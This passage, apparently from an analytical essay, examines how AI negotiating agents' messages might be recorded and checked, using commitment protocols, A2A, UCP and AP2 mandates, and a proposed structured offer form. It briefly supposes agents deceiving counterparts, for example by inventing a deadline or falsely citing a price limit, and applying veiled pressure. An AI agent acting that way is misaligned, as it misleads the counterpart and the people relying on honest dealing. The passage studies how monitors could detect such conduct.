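| The buyer sends the promise on Tuesday | Created | An order, if the seller holds its price |
| The seller raises its price on Wednesday | Expired | Nothing |
| The price is still $102 at noon on Friday | Detached | An order by 5 p.m., with no further conditions |
| The order arrives at 3 p.m. | Discharged | Nothing more |
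| No order has arrived by 5 p.m. | Violated | Any remedy the two sides agreed on |

Chopra and Singh designed their language so that ordinary database queries can find every violated commitment. A second commitment can specify the remedy, such as a 110% refund from a merchant that fails to ship. If a buyer doesn't place a promised order, the monitor can detect the violation without knowing whether the buyer lied, later found a better price or never had authority to order.

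The wording has to be precise. If the buyer's promise had no deadline, the buyer could never violate the promise, because the order could always still arrive. Chopra and Singh also show how a merchant can promise too much by accident. If its rule is that paying a price brings delivery of an item, and the rule holds for every price and every item, a customer who pays once is entitled to the whole catalogue.

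The other side must also be able to see the events that matter. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2015), in *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols*, compare buying something over a shop counter with having a courier deliver it. At the counter, the shopkeeper and the customer both see the money and goods change hands. With a courier, the shopkeeper can't see the delivery and has to rely on the courier's tracking service. Baldoni and colleagues treat the tracking notice as a separate commitment, which makes the courier answerable if it is false.

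The component seller would have the same difficulty if the buyer had promised to order "unless another supplier quotes less than $100". If no order arrived, the seller couldn't tell whether the buyer had broken its promise or received a lower quote. A marketplace that handled all the quotes could confirm that a quote below $100 existed without revealing the supplier or the price. This would stop the buyer from inventing a quote, but not from asking a friendly supplier to send one it didn't intend to honor.

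Commitments are a poor fit for threats. The party that receives a promise wants it kept and will complain if it isn't. If the buyer "commits" to taking its order elsewhere unless the price falls to $97, that commitment is formally owed to the seller, who would gladly release the buyer from it. A marketplace that wanted to discourage bluffing would have to keep its own count of how often each buyer carried out its threats.

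### What today's protocols record

Current protocols for agents don't define messages by the sender's beliefs, but they leave most of the bargaining in free text. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a widely discussed standard for exchanges between agents from different developers. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 standardises a card describing the agent, a task, a message and the task's output. None of these identifies a message as a concession or a threat. Each part of a message can be text, raw bytes, a web link or structured data, so an agent could send its offer as data and its arguments as text, or put everything in one friendly paragraph. A2A also doesn't require agents to share their internal thoughts or plans, a principle it calls "opaque execution".

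Record-keeping becomes much stricter at checkout. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) sets out how agents buy from online shops. Its *AP2 Mandates Extension* (25 August 2026 version) requires the business to sign the items, prices and totals. In one example, the business signs for two widgets at $25 each plus $4 tax, a total of $54. If anyone changes a figure afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The terms lapse after six hours unless the business sets another time.

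The customer's side then has to show that it authorised the purchase. It does so under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 and later donated to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. A customer can sign the final terms in person or sign an "open mandate" in advance. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent may then buy tickets that meet those conditions, but conventional software, rather than a language model, has to check that the tickets meet them.

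The merchant's signature signals that it will fulfil the order, so together the signed documents amount to the kind of public commitment Singh wanted. They cover the deal but not the negotiation that led to it. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the details of how shopping agents and merchants communicate as outside its scope, and the UCP checkout has no field for a counteroffer. In a dispute, the documents could prove that a customer's agent had authority to pay $54, but not that the merchant's agent had invented a deadline to get that price.

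One of AP2's principles is "Verifiable Intent, Not Inferred Action", but "intent" here means what the customer authorised the agent to buy, not what the agent was trying to achieve with a particular message. A mandate can still help the manufacturer's own monitor. If the manufacturer has signed a limit of $101 a unit and its agent tells the seller that the company forbids it to go above $95, the monitor can catch the false statement by comparing the two numbers. Mandates help the supplier less, because a merchant receives the checkout mandate only when the agent completes the purchase. That is too late for a seller that turned away another customer on Tuesday because of an agent's promise.

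### The buyer's message as a form

AP2 and UCP were designed for shopping, but a marketplace for components could require similar fields during the negotiation itself. On a form, the buyer's original message, with its remark about "how others have approached their sourcing", might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Offer | 1,000 units at $97 each |
| Condition | The seller accepts by 5 p.m. on Friday |
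| If the seller accepts | The buyer must place the order that day |
| If the seller does not accept | The offer lapses, and the buyer asks two other suppliers for quotes on Monday |
| Comment | "We value this partnership and are confident we can find a figure that suits us both." |

The form required the buyer to decide things that its original message left open, including a price and whether "others" meant other suppliers. A buyer that only wanted benchmarks would have written that it planned to compare the seller's price with published figures. Coders who disagreed about whether the original message was a threat should find the completed form much easier to label, and a program could read the price and deadline without interpreting prose.

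The seller still doesn't know the buyer's reservation value. If the offer is binding, the buyer will pay at least $97 but might go to $101. The seller also doesn't know whether the buyer is sincere about asking for other quotes. If the requests go through the marketplace, it can check on Monday whether the buyer sent them, but not whether the buyer meant to use the quotes.

The comment field is harder to deal with. Suppose the buyer adds, "Our director has lost patience, and I'd hate to see what that means for your team." This is plainly pressure, but nothing in the other fields corresponds to it. The marketplace could announce that comments aren't binding, but that wouldn't stop them from influencing the seller's agent. In the experiments by Lorè and colleagues, nonbinding one-sentence messages changed how agents played. The marketplace could instead delete comments before the seller's agent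 reads them, but that would also remove useful explanations, such as "Our production line stops if we don't have parts by June", which might lead the seller to offer faster delivery for a higher price.

A form also collects only what the sender is willing to write down. If the marketplace fines buyers for making threats, a buyer that wants to threaten will leave the consequence field blank and hint at the consequence in the comment. Forms should therefore work best for offers, deadlines and delivery terms, which both sides usually want to make clear, and worst for threats and other moves that a monitor most wants to find.

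### What plain terms cost

Vagueness has legitimate uses in bargaining. A buyer can wonder aloud whether faster payment "might make a difference" and drop the subject if the seller isn't interested. Neither side has made an offer or rejected one, so neither loses face. People evidently value this, since many of Lee and Pinker's students stayed vague even when an explicit offer carried no risk.

A formal language can leave agents some room to explore terms without committing to them. FIPA's "call for proposal" lets an agent ask for terms without offering any, and a marketplace could add a label for non-binding suggestions. But if a buyer suggests paying within ten days in return for a discount, the seller still learns that early payment is possible and may ask for it without lowering the price.

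Plain terms might also harden positions. A buyer that hints at leaving can keep talking after Friday, but one that puts the threat on a form must either act on it or visibly back down. If the marketplace counts unexecuted threats as bluffs, it penalises the buyer for changing its mind, even when that would have saved the deal. Diplomats avoid some of this rigidity by using courteous phrases that other diplomats understand. A marketplace could instead let an offer expire without recording a breach, and require a stated consequence only when the buyer wants to claim one.

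This worry about hardened positions so far rests on argument rather than evidence from agents. The work on commitments is mainly definitions and proofs, and the payment specifications set rules without comparing ways of bargaining. Researchers could test the argument by giving the same pairs of agents the same limits, having half of them negotiate in free text and half on forms, and counting how many possible deals each group missed.

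A client could lose a lot if the form of negotiation reveals its limits. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 came much closer to the best possible earnings once it knew its opponent's hidden position. The plum buyer in FIPA's example reveals its limit, because its call for proposals includes the condition that the price be below 10. The seller in the example proposes $5, but one that wanted more would have started at $9.99.

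Suppose the component marketplace required every buyer that mentions leaving to state the highest price at which it would stay. A flexible buyer would pay up to $101, but a seller unsure of this might settle at $97. If the buyer tells the truth, the seller can hold out for $101, which would cost the buyer an extra $4,000 on 1,000 units. The buyer would therefore do better to write "$97", and the marketplace couldn't check that this was false. The marketplace could avoid this problem by asking for a binding offer instead of a limit, because an offer of $97 shows only that the buyer will pay at least that much.

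AP2's designers tried to limit such leaks. Agents must reveal only the parts of an open mandate that someone needs to check the purchase, and the budget belongs in a payment mandate that goes to payment companies rather than the merchant. But AP2 also allows one company to play several roles, so a merchant that processes its own payments could see the customer's budget. It would normally see the budget only after setting the price, but it could remember the figure for the next time the customer's agent came back.

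Revealing priorities may do less harm than revealing limits. In Cosentino and colleagues' car sales, buyers even gained when only the seller had a list of the buyers' priorities, though a tougher seller might have charged more for whatever the buyer wanted most.
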